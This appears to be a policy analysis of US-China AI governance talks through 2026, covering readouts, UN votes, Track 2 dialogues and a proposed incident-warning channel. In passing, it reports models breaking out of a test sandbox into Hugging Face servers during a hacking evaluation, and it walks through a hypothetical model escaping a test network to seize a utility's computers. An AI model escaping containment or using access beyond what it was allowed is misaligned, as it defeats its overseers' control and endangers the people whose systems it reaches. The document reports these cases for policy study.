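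*Contending Frames* (Imbrie et al., 2021) compares the language of competition with three other popular ways of describing AI: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that American claims about a race to superintelligence go well beyond the evidence that China is in one, and that such claims could become self-fulfilling. The Chinese texts above mostly fit this argument, since they focus on catching up, spreading AI through industry and avoiding dependence on foreigners, rather than on reaching superintelligence first. However, published documents are unlikely to reveal a secret programme, and a government could begin one without changing its public statements.

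### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the byline Qing Yuan. The article warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that this could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet.

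Qing Yuan gives more ordinary examples of why one country cannot handle AI risks alone. Criminals used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and investigators traced the attacks to more than one country. In other cases, a single flaw in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and the response was delayed because governments had different rules about when to report such flaws and to whom. These cases are a good argument for something like the incident channel, whatever one's views about superintelligence.

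Qing Yuan also attacks American policy in the essay, accusing "certain countries" of imposing round after round of export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the UN. In this account, the resulting distrust has held up work on military AI, sharing of open models and joint assessment of risks. The essay therefore presents AI as a common danger and blames the United States for the failure to deal with it. Both claims could be true, but the second gives Beijing a reason to ask for looser chip controls before it offers anything on safety.

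*Qiushi*'s website had made a similar case in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The models had been taking a test of their hacking skills. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026) presents the incident as an example of what happens when the United States leaves AI to the market and neglects safety, though it also takes the danger itself seriously. It compares the incident to a student leaving an exam to search the teacher's desk for the answers, and explains why an AI could do harm without malice, by pursuing its goal too single-mindedly. It also quotes a sceptic, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

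The November essay is probably more than a performance for Americans, since it was written in Chinese for Party officials. *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), an extract published on the journal's website, kept the warning about human survival and left out the section on export controls. Foreign analysts do read *Qiushi*, as Sheehan's reaction shows, but its main readers are people in the Chinese system who want to know which opinions are acceptable, and the view that AI could escape human control now seems to be one of them.

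That is still far from a decision to slow down. The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and Xi's own public speeches in July and November went no further than calling for human control. Qing Yuan wants firm safety limits but also reasonable room for industry to experiment. The essay recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust for harder ones.

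Each of the small steps Jervis recommended involves a little restraint, so each side learns whether the other will keep its word when it could gain by breaking it. But neither government has much to gain by cheating on a flood warning, so they could cooperate on disaster relief for years and learn almost nothing about whether either would keep a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

### Signatures and votes

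Governments also show their preferences by which declarations they sign and how they vote. The table covers the main civilian texts since 2023, none of which legally requires either country to restrict its AI.

| Text or decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
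| UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, July 2024 | Co-sponsored it | Proposed it |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Declined to sign | Signed |
| UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue, August 2025 | Let it pass without a vote | Let it pass without a vote |
| Appointment of the UN panel's members, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
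| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety, recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's resolution in the UN General Assembly. This was easy because neither resolution committed anyone to much, but it shows that the two governments could publicly agree on a description of the problem while the United States was restricting chip sales to China.

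The two governments diverged after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, which about 60 other parties supported. In September of that year, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, published a few months earlier, had identified the role of bodies like the UN as a point on which American and Chinese policy statements disagreed.

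The clearest split came over the UN's new scientific panel, whose 40 experts are meant to assess evidence about AI and have no power to regulate it. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The August 2025 resolution that created the panel also set up a yearly global dialogue on AI governance, with its first meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

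China's votes are weak evidence that it is the more cooperative of the two, because it gave up very little by casting them. The panel cannot inspect a Chinese lab, and joining a majority that included most of Europe and the developing world was popular. A government that intended to race as hard as it could might well have voted the same way.

The American vote is more informative because it was unpopular. If Washington had been indifferent to the panel, it could have let the appointments through, as it did with the resolution that created the panel. Its willingness to vote almost alone suggests that the administration objects to UN involvement in AI, even when the UN only produces reports. But the administration does not object to every agreement, since it endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration that same month and agreed to talks with Beijing in May. It seems to dislike large institutions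 more than dealing with China.

### China's appeal to developing countries

Beijing has also created an international institution. Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later Xi announced that it had been established in Shanghai. He called it China's answer to "the call of the Global South" and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

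Some observers think China's language about sharing AI is aimed mainly at developing countries, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. Beijing launched its first initiative at a forum for countries in its infrastructure programme, and it prefers to work through the UN, where developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of venture investment in AI. Chinese texts describe this gap as an injustice caused partly by American export controls.

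China's concern for these countries may be sincere even though it is also courting them. Many of them lack computing power, data in their own languages and a say in setting rules, so Chinese help could be worth having whatever Beijing's motives are. Under its Action Plan, the United States is courting some of the same governments, but it offers them a chance to buy American technology. Vance made the same sales pitch in Paris when he promised that the United States would be the "partner of choice".

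However, generosity towards Kenya or Indonesia is weak evidence about how China will behave towards the United States. China would have reason to offer developing countries training and weather forecasts whether it wanted to manage AI's dangers with Washington or to win those countries' votes and business in a contest with it. The promises Xi made in July cost some money but do not restrict what China's labs can build. The new organisation could eventually provide better evidence if it published safety tests of Chinese models or adopted rules that Chinese labs found expensive to follow, because Beijing would then be accepting limits on its own industry in return for other countries' support.

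## The first official AI dialogue in 2024 and the expert talks around it

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should talk about the dangers of AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They did not hold a second round for more than two years, and in the meantime scholars, retired officers and former officials held most of the discussions.

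### What each government wanted from Geneva

The two governments announced different agendas. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), published the day before, promised an exchange of views on how each government understood and addressed the risks of advanced AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese foreign ministry said both sides had agreed to discuss the technology's risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item was vague enough to include export controls, so the Americans had some warning that China would bring them up.

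Washington also ruled out joint development before the meeting. Han (2024), writing in the *South China Morning Post*, quoted an American official who expected no joint statement or particular result and said the meeting would not promote technical collaboration or joint frontier research.

The Japan Times (2024) reported that each side sent about nine officials, who talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technologies, led the American team, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. According to Geopolitechs' translation of China's account, his team included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning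 agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

Each government published a readout, its own summary of the meeting, afterwards. The table compares the White House readout with the official English version of China's, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
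| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Risk | Compared approaches to safety; raised misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | Compared views on risks and governance; both sides saw opportunities as well as risks |
| Export controls | Not mentioned | Objected to American "restrictions and repression" |
| Role of the UN | Not mentioned; called for "global consensus" on safe and trustworthy AI | Wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI |
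| Future contact | Wanted to keep lines of communication open | Both sides would keep implementing what the presidents had agreed |

The United States accused China of misusing AI and China protested about chips, but each government's account included only its own complaint. Geopolitechs translated the Chinese protest more mildly, as a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure", so the word "repression" is weak evidence that anyone lost their temper.

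The United States had proposed the General Assembly's first AI resolution two months earlier, so its silence about the UN was probably not hostility to all UN work on AI. The disagreement was over who would write the rules. Geopolitechs noted in its 2024 commentary that the Americans seemed reluctant even to use words like "rules" or "standards", while China wanted both, set by broad consensus rather than dominated by small groups of American allies.

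### Experts on one side, diplomats on the other

Accounts of the dialogue usually attribute its thin result to mismatched delegations. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same account. Four attendees similarly told reporters for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

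The delegation lists only partly fit this account. Chhabra and Center were policy officials, and China's team included people from several bodies that regulate or fund AI. The two delegations differed more clearly in who led them. Geopolitechs noted that Beijing had chosen the officials who manage relations with the United States to lead its side, rather than the foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles international negotiations on AI. It concluded that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, as it had seen climate talks, and that AI safety was a secondary concern.

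Some Chinese accounts give a different impression. Xu and Sun (2024), in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, wrote that the two sides had agreed to discuss AI risks, particularly the safety of advanced systems, the subject the Americans had come to discuss. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) quoted experts who blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation. Beijing's readout confirms that China raised the chip controls, so the dispute is over whether it was changing the subject. China could reasonably say that it wasn't, because the agenda included "other issues of respective concern."

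Ryan Hass, a China specialist who has worked on the subject in government, blames poor preparation by both sides. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. His account is compatible with Singer's but spreads the responsibility more evenly, since either government could have insisted on settling the agenda first.

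Many Chinese experts also doubted that they had much to learn from Washington. According to Geopolitechs, some thought China was already ahead in regulating AI, because Chinese companies had to follow rules on watermarks, training data and safety evaluations while American companies made voluntary commitments. Experts who believed this might have found an American presentation on extreme risks unconvincing even if chips had never come up.

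China's protest about chips is weak evidence of whether it cared about safety, because a government that had lost access to chips would probably protest regardless. Its reported lack of interest in runaway AI is more informative. If Beijing had come mainly to trade safety promises for chips, it would have done better to exaggerate its fears and demand concessions for easing them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the lack of interest was real. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports his view that Chinese officials were less focused than Americans on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and found talk of losing control of it abstract. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its risks.

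Whichever of them is right about 2024, China's requests had changed by July 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reports that a source told Reuters Beijing wanted technical discussions from the Americans instead of political talks, which is almost the reverse of the complaint about Geneva.

### Why a second round took so long

Sullivan met Foreign Minister Wang Yi near Beijing in August 2024. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) reports only that the two men discussed progress and "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Only Beijing publicly promised another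 meeting, and without a date the promise did not bind it to anything. In November, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Biden left office in January 2025 without a second round of AI talks.

One explanation for the gap is that the new administration didn't want the talks. A week after Geneva, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that Trump might suspend them. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but that they "didn't seem particularly interested". He has a motive to blame his successors, but Geopolitechs also describes Washington as lukewarm after Trump's return. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May 2026 that there was almost no support among American policymakers for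 formal talks with China on governing AI. He attributed this to a belief that the race was winner-takes-all.

Trump's presidency cannot explain the slow progress in the eight months between the Geneva meeting and his inauguration, so Sullivan's other explanation is more useful for that period. He believes that Xi and Wang were convinced of the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take years. He also says that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he says that even the simple sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate.

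The two explanations probably cover different periods. Under Biden, the Americans wanted to talk about extreme risks and the Chinese were in no hurry. From January 2025, Washington's lack of interest would have been enough to prevent a meeting, whatever Beijing wanted. At Davos in January 2026, the Chinese scholar Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for reviving the official dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

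Both governments said they were committed to dialogue, but those commitments did not end the gap in talks. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find software flaws alarmed officials in both capitals. Trump and Xi agreed the following month to resume talks.

### The people who kept talking

The unofficial talks began before the official ones and continued without them. One of the longest-running, between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), began in 2019. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) describes a November 2025 meeting in Dubai of more than 30 people, including CISS director Da Wei and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They worked on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and on what each side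 means by "loss of control". They also played through two scenarios, one about threats from non-state groups and the other about AI systems that behave inconsistently.

Tsinghua CISS announced these topics but no agreed set of tiers, and neither government is known to have adopted one. In at least one case the governments influenced the experts, since the Dubai group took up AI and nuclear weapons after the two presidents had made their statement. The experts are more likely to have influenced the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, had called in May for a way to communicate about AI incidents. But at about the same time an American official told reporters that the White House already wanted a channel for communicating about AI, so the idea may not have come from the experts.

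A series of talks on military AI is more likely to have influenced governments. Its participants include Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported on a meeting held the same week as the official dialogue in Geneva. In an earlier exercise, one imaginary country's AI-guided weapon killed another country's pilot, and the first country had to persuade the second that the algorithm was at fault. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this without detailed evidence about how the weapon had been tested. A former American official who took part said the exercise helped move the Chinese participants from general principles to technical detail.

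The group worked on shared definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and guidelines for testing AI. Its American members met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the results of the Woodside summit without Track 2 talks, because officials first had to become comfortable with a complicated subject. The claim is plausible, but the participant was anonymous and had an interest in showing that the talks matter. Putting AI on the agenda is also a much smaller step than adopting a code of conduct.

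The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a broader dialogue with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Former officials, academics and people from industry met in Beijing in October 2025 and signed off on the joint recommendations in the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). The participants want the two countries to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also want leading labs to discuss loss of control, and testing methods that work in both countries. One obstacle they identified is the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", so the two sides may agree on a phrase and mean different things by it.

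The same document recommends that both governments replace broad chip restrictions with permits for uses that don't affect national security. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association, who would have had an interest in that. Washington began reviewing H200 sales case by case in January 2026, but the recommendations already mention a charge on those sales, so they are poor evidence that the experts inspired the change. As in Geneva, the delegates discussed both safety and chips, but because these talks were unofficial, they could recommend progress on both without being responsible for delivering it.

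The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists signed a statement proposing red lines for AI, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Neither government mentioned red lines in its readout of the Geneva talks two months later.

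Some channels have published much less. Wang Chao of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) led a dialogue that brought former ambassador Cui Tiankai together with Craig Mundie, a former senior Microsoft executive, and former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers. CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024) reported "candid and in-depth discussions" by video, but no joint text. The group met again in February 2025, a month after Trump took office, according to Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully*.

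Chinese officials took part in the Track 1.5 dialogue held in Beijing on 25 August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), citing the state broadcaster CCTV, lists participants from Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, and American participants including the Asia Society, a non-profit. The agenda covered AI, political trust and trade. Participants in the dialogue, which began in 2023, have proposed measures for cooperation before, but CCTV did not report that either government had adopted any.

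### How much unofficial talks reveal

R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, told Hass that such talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". That deniability makes the talks a poor guide to government policy. In March 2024, prominent Chinese scientists signed a statement about AI escaping human control, but at the official talks in Geneva that May, according to people in the room, Chinese officials treated the same worry as academic.

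Willingness to attend is not strong evidence of cooperative intentions either. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, argued that talks help the United States see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and perhaps exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A participant in the military talks assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and didn't mind because the point was to convey information. A Project Syndicate commentary added that both governments want the rest of the world to see them talking.

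But deniability also lets people admit things that officials would avoid. At the digital economy dialogue, Chinese participants accepted that retaliating with rare earth controls could lose China market share, and Americans accepted that those controls were hurting their chip and defence industries. Such admissions are more believable than general support for cooperation because they weaken the speaker's own side in a negotiation. They are better evidence of how specialists see the problem than of what either government will do.

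The military group's draft standards on accidents cover how a country would investigate the failure of an AI weapon, and how its rival could trust it not to return the weapon to service before fixing the fault. The standards could eventually provide evidence about governments, because a military that adopted such a rule and withdrew a useful weapon to comply with it would be giving up military capability to reassure the other side.

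## The official AI talks of 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI. Their trade negotiators held the first exchange in New York in September, and within a week the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They promised another exchange in November, when the presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen. By early December, neither government had published any record of the November exchange.

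### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. He described the countries as "two leading AI powers" that needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The short report gave no date or agenda for the talks. AI Safety in China reports that the *People's Daily* had already raised the subject just before the summit, calling AI safety a challenge that China and the United States shared, alongside climate change.

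Bessent told CNBC that the talks would be about best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. This looks like an easy place to start, because neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have a model that can hack into power stations.

But any rule strict enough to keep powerful models away from criminal groups would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones. The leading American companies keep their best models' weights secret, so a criminal group would have to steal them, but it can download many of the strongest Chinese models for free. MacCarthy and Schonander advised in July that the talks should avoid open-model policy, export controls, and access to American models. That would leave subjects such as cyberattacks, misuse of AI to make weapons, and unreliable systems.

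Bessent also insisted that America was "the undisputed leader" in AI. Semafor found that even Americans who saw value in the talks were wary of trusting China, that others thought the talks could backfire, and that the disagreement did not follow party lines. Bessent therefore had a domestic reason to claim a lead, since he could then present the talks as something the United States was doing from strength. The claim is less helpful in the talks themselves, because the Chinese government may suspect that any shared limit is meant to preserve the American lead. Sullivan had met that suspicion when Chinese officials treated American proposals as "a trap".

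### New York in September

In July, Quartz cited a Reuters report, based on five anonymous sources, that the two governments were planning AI talks for September but had not settled the dates, participants or agenda. The talks took place in New York the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer attended for the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs trade negotiations with Washington, led the Chinese side.

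On 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) quoted him in *Bessent*, an Associated Press report, as wanting more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". Xinhua reported only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

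China's commerce ministry confirmed four days later that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. The ministry listed the trade subjects in some detail, including tariff cuts and two new boards for trade and investment, but did not say what the AI discussion covered.

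In some ways the public knows less about the AI discussion in New York than about the 2024 talks in Geneva. For Geneva, Beijing listed the agencies on its team, and both governments published their complaints. Neither government has said how long the New York discussion lasted or whether any technical experts took part, so it is unclear whether Beijing got the technical discussion it had reportedly wanted.

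Accounts of the New York talks don't mention a Chinese protest about chips, which had been the best-known part of the Geneva talks. This could be progress, or it could be because the AI discussion took place during a trade negotiation, and He Lifeng could raise chips in another session that weekend. The missing protest is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has stopped connecting chips with AI.

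### The two September texts

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. The White House published its list of outcomes late on the 25th, and China published its own the next day. The table compares the AI passages in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with those in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

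| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
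| The channel | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Chips, or limits on models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The passages make the same points in the same order and in nearly the same words, so officials almost certainly negotiated them together. That makes them better evidence of agreement than the separate Geneva readouts. But the two governments agreed on very little. Each passage is three sentences long, and neither requires the United States or China to test, delay or withhold a model.

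The two governments' accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House announced that the presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, a change Trump wants because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China's list of outcomes includes no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Perhaps Xi agreed out of politeness and his officials ignored it, or perhaps the White House overstated what he said. The difference is harmless as long as both governments know that the American term covers all AI. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who understood "SI incident" that way might not report an accident with an ordinary model.

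The difference in dates is probably less important. Unlike "in November", "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October. The South Korean news agency Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, took the American wording to refer to the presidents' planned meeting in Shenzhen. Either version was firmer than Beijing's undated promise of 2024, because naming a month let observers check whether the promise had been kept.

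The White House also wrote as if the dialogue already existed, but China's wording, which treated it as something still to be set up, seems to have been more accurate. Six weeks later, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reported Bessent as saying that the countries were "currently establishing" it.

The announcement that both presidents had agreed to a warning system came less than a week after Bessent publicly proposed one. The two governments had taken more than a year to agree on a single sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024. One reason for the speed may be that officials had been preparing since May, when the White House already wanted some kind of channel. Another is that the governments left the hard questions for later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid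 AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

Trump still described AI as a race. He said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had also said that slowing down would help China catch up. These views were consistent with the agreement, since a warning about an accident doesn't slow anyone's research. The agreement is therefore evidence for risk reduction between rivals, but it provides almost no evidence about whether either president would accept a limit. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) also noted that the summit had launched the dialogue but left the competition over technology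 unresolved.

China gave the dialogue a more ambitious purpose, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Because the joint wording refers to "risks and benefits", Washington can say that it is discussing accidents, while Beijing can ask why a dialogue about benefits doesn't include access to chips.

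### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the talks in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between "our two systems". He expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This was close to the modest technical exchange MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended, and broader than his aim in May of keeping models away from non-state actors.

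Exchanging test methods would be more demanding than exchanging views. To check whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, a company needs dangerous questions and a way to recognise correct answers. Sharing the full test would show the other country which steps American or Chinese experts consider hardest. The two sides could share less sensitive information, such as how long they test a model and who can stop its release, but then each would have to trust the other's account of the results.

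Reports of the speech differed in emphasis. The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, led with Bessent's warning that the countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Shi and Liu's Xinhua report left out the warning and quoted his remark that the presidents had "forged a friendship". Both quotations were genuine, but a Chinese reader who relied on Xinhua would have had a warmer impression of American policy than Bessent's audience did.

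A week later the exchange had still not happened. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as due that month. The day before, BIS had published its new chip rule, which gave Beijing another complaint just before the presidents met.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the end of the APEC summit. EconoTimes reported that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, which Trump could accept while still opposing global rules. The two sides also reached an understanding on AI and military decisions at the meeting.

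No public record shows that the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. By early December, neither government had published a date, a list of delegates or a readout. The governments may have counted the presidents' own discussion as the exchange, as Yonhap had expected. In that case, they formally kept the promise, but officials had not yet held the kind of detailed talks on testing that Bessent described. The meeting may instead have been delayed, perhaps because of the chip rule or because nobody had finished preparing for it. A secret meeting seems less likely, since both governments like to be seen talking.

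The outcomes of the year's talks differ in how much they ask of each government.

| Outcome | Type | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Hold official talks on AI (May) | Agreement to talk | Held in New York in September |
| SI Dialogue, with an exchange in November (September) | Agreement to talk | No public record of a separate exchange |
| Incident channel (September) | Procedure | No public sign that it is operating |
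| Exchange methods for testing models (November) | Bessent's expectation, not a joint commitment | No public record of any exchange |
| Understanding on AI and military decisions (November) | Closest to a limit on conduct | Reached in Shenzhen |

Two governments could talk for years without agreeing on a procedure, and they could run a good warning system without ever limiting what their companies build.

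### What is known about the incident channel

American officials have described the channel's scope in three ways. In September, Bessent proposed warnings about AI incidents that could affect national security. The joint wording a few days later covered AI incidents in general, without requiring that they be serious. In November, Bessent said either nation should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents "involving its models", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

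Those last words most naturally mean that each country reports accidents with its own models, which could leave out many incidents. Suppose a criminal gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack American hospitals. Beijing may not know about the attack, and may reasonably say that China is no longer responsible for a model anyone can download. Washington would know about it, but would be reporting an incident with another country's model. The channel might be most useful in such cases, because each government would have information that the other needed.

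As EconoTimes noted, neither government has publicly said who will staff the channel or what will happen after a warning. Nor has either announced a threshold for sending one, a deadline, or a duty to reply. It is also unclear whether the channel is a telephone line, a secure message system or a list of officials to call.

The military arrangements are separate. According to China's September text, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If a military AI system caused an accident, officials would need to know whether to use the military's line, the AI channel or both. Otherwise, each office might assume the other had sent the warning, which would be more dangerous than sending it twice.

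Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that gaps like these can make an agreement fail even when both leaders want it to work. Agencies have to be able to evaluate models, set thresholds, coordinate economic and security officials, and approve next steps. Without such agencies, the paper warns, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". It describes distrust and rivalry as the more fundamental problems, but argues that divided bureaucracies explain why moments of political goodwill often produce no results. Turnover makes this worse in the United States, where many senior officials leave with each administration.

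### One accident, step by step

Suppose a Chinese company is testing a new model's hacking skills on a closed network. The model gets out, much as OpenAI's models did in July, and starts taking over computers at an electricity company in Ohio, though nobody in China intended this.

The September agreement is between governments and mentions no duty for companies. A company has to notice a problem first, and then decide whether to tell its own government. An engineer who thinks the problem can be fixed by morning has a reason to wait before reporting it.

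If the company reports the incident, officials in Beijing have to decide whether it meets the threshold for a warning. An attack on an electricity company would meet any of Bessent's descriptions. But in the first hour, the officials might know only that a model had reached an unknown foreign computer, which could belong to a power station or host a student's website. A threshold based on damage would delay a warning until the damage was clear. A threshold based on behaviour, such as any escape from a test environment onto a foreign network, would produce more false alarms but much faster warnings.

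Someone then has to send the message. The sender would reveal the least by saying only that a Chinese model has caused an accident and China is not attacking. Telling the Americans which computers the model had reached, how it got in and how to stop it would be more useful, but it would also reveal what the model could do, and perhaps a flaw in American software that Chinese intelligence would rather keep secret.

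An official in Washington would have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that really was attacking the electricity company would also call it an accident. As in the unofficial exercise about an AI-guided weapon, the explanation would persuade nobody without detailed test records. The promised exchange on testing could help, because records in a familiar format would be quicker to check. The Americans would still need someone in China to answer technical questions in the middle of the night, and no published commitment requires anyone to answer their call.

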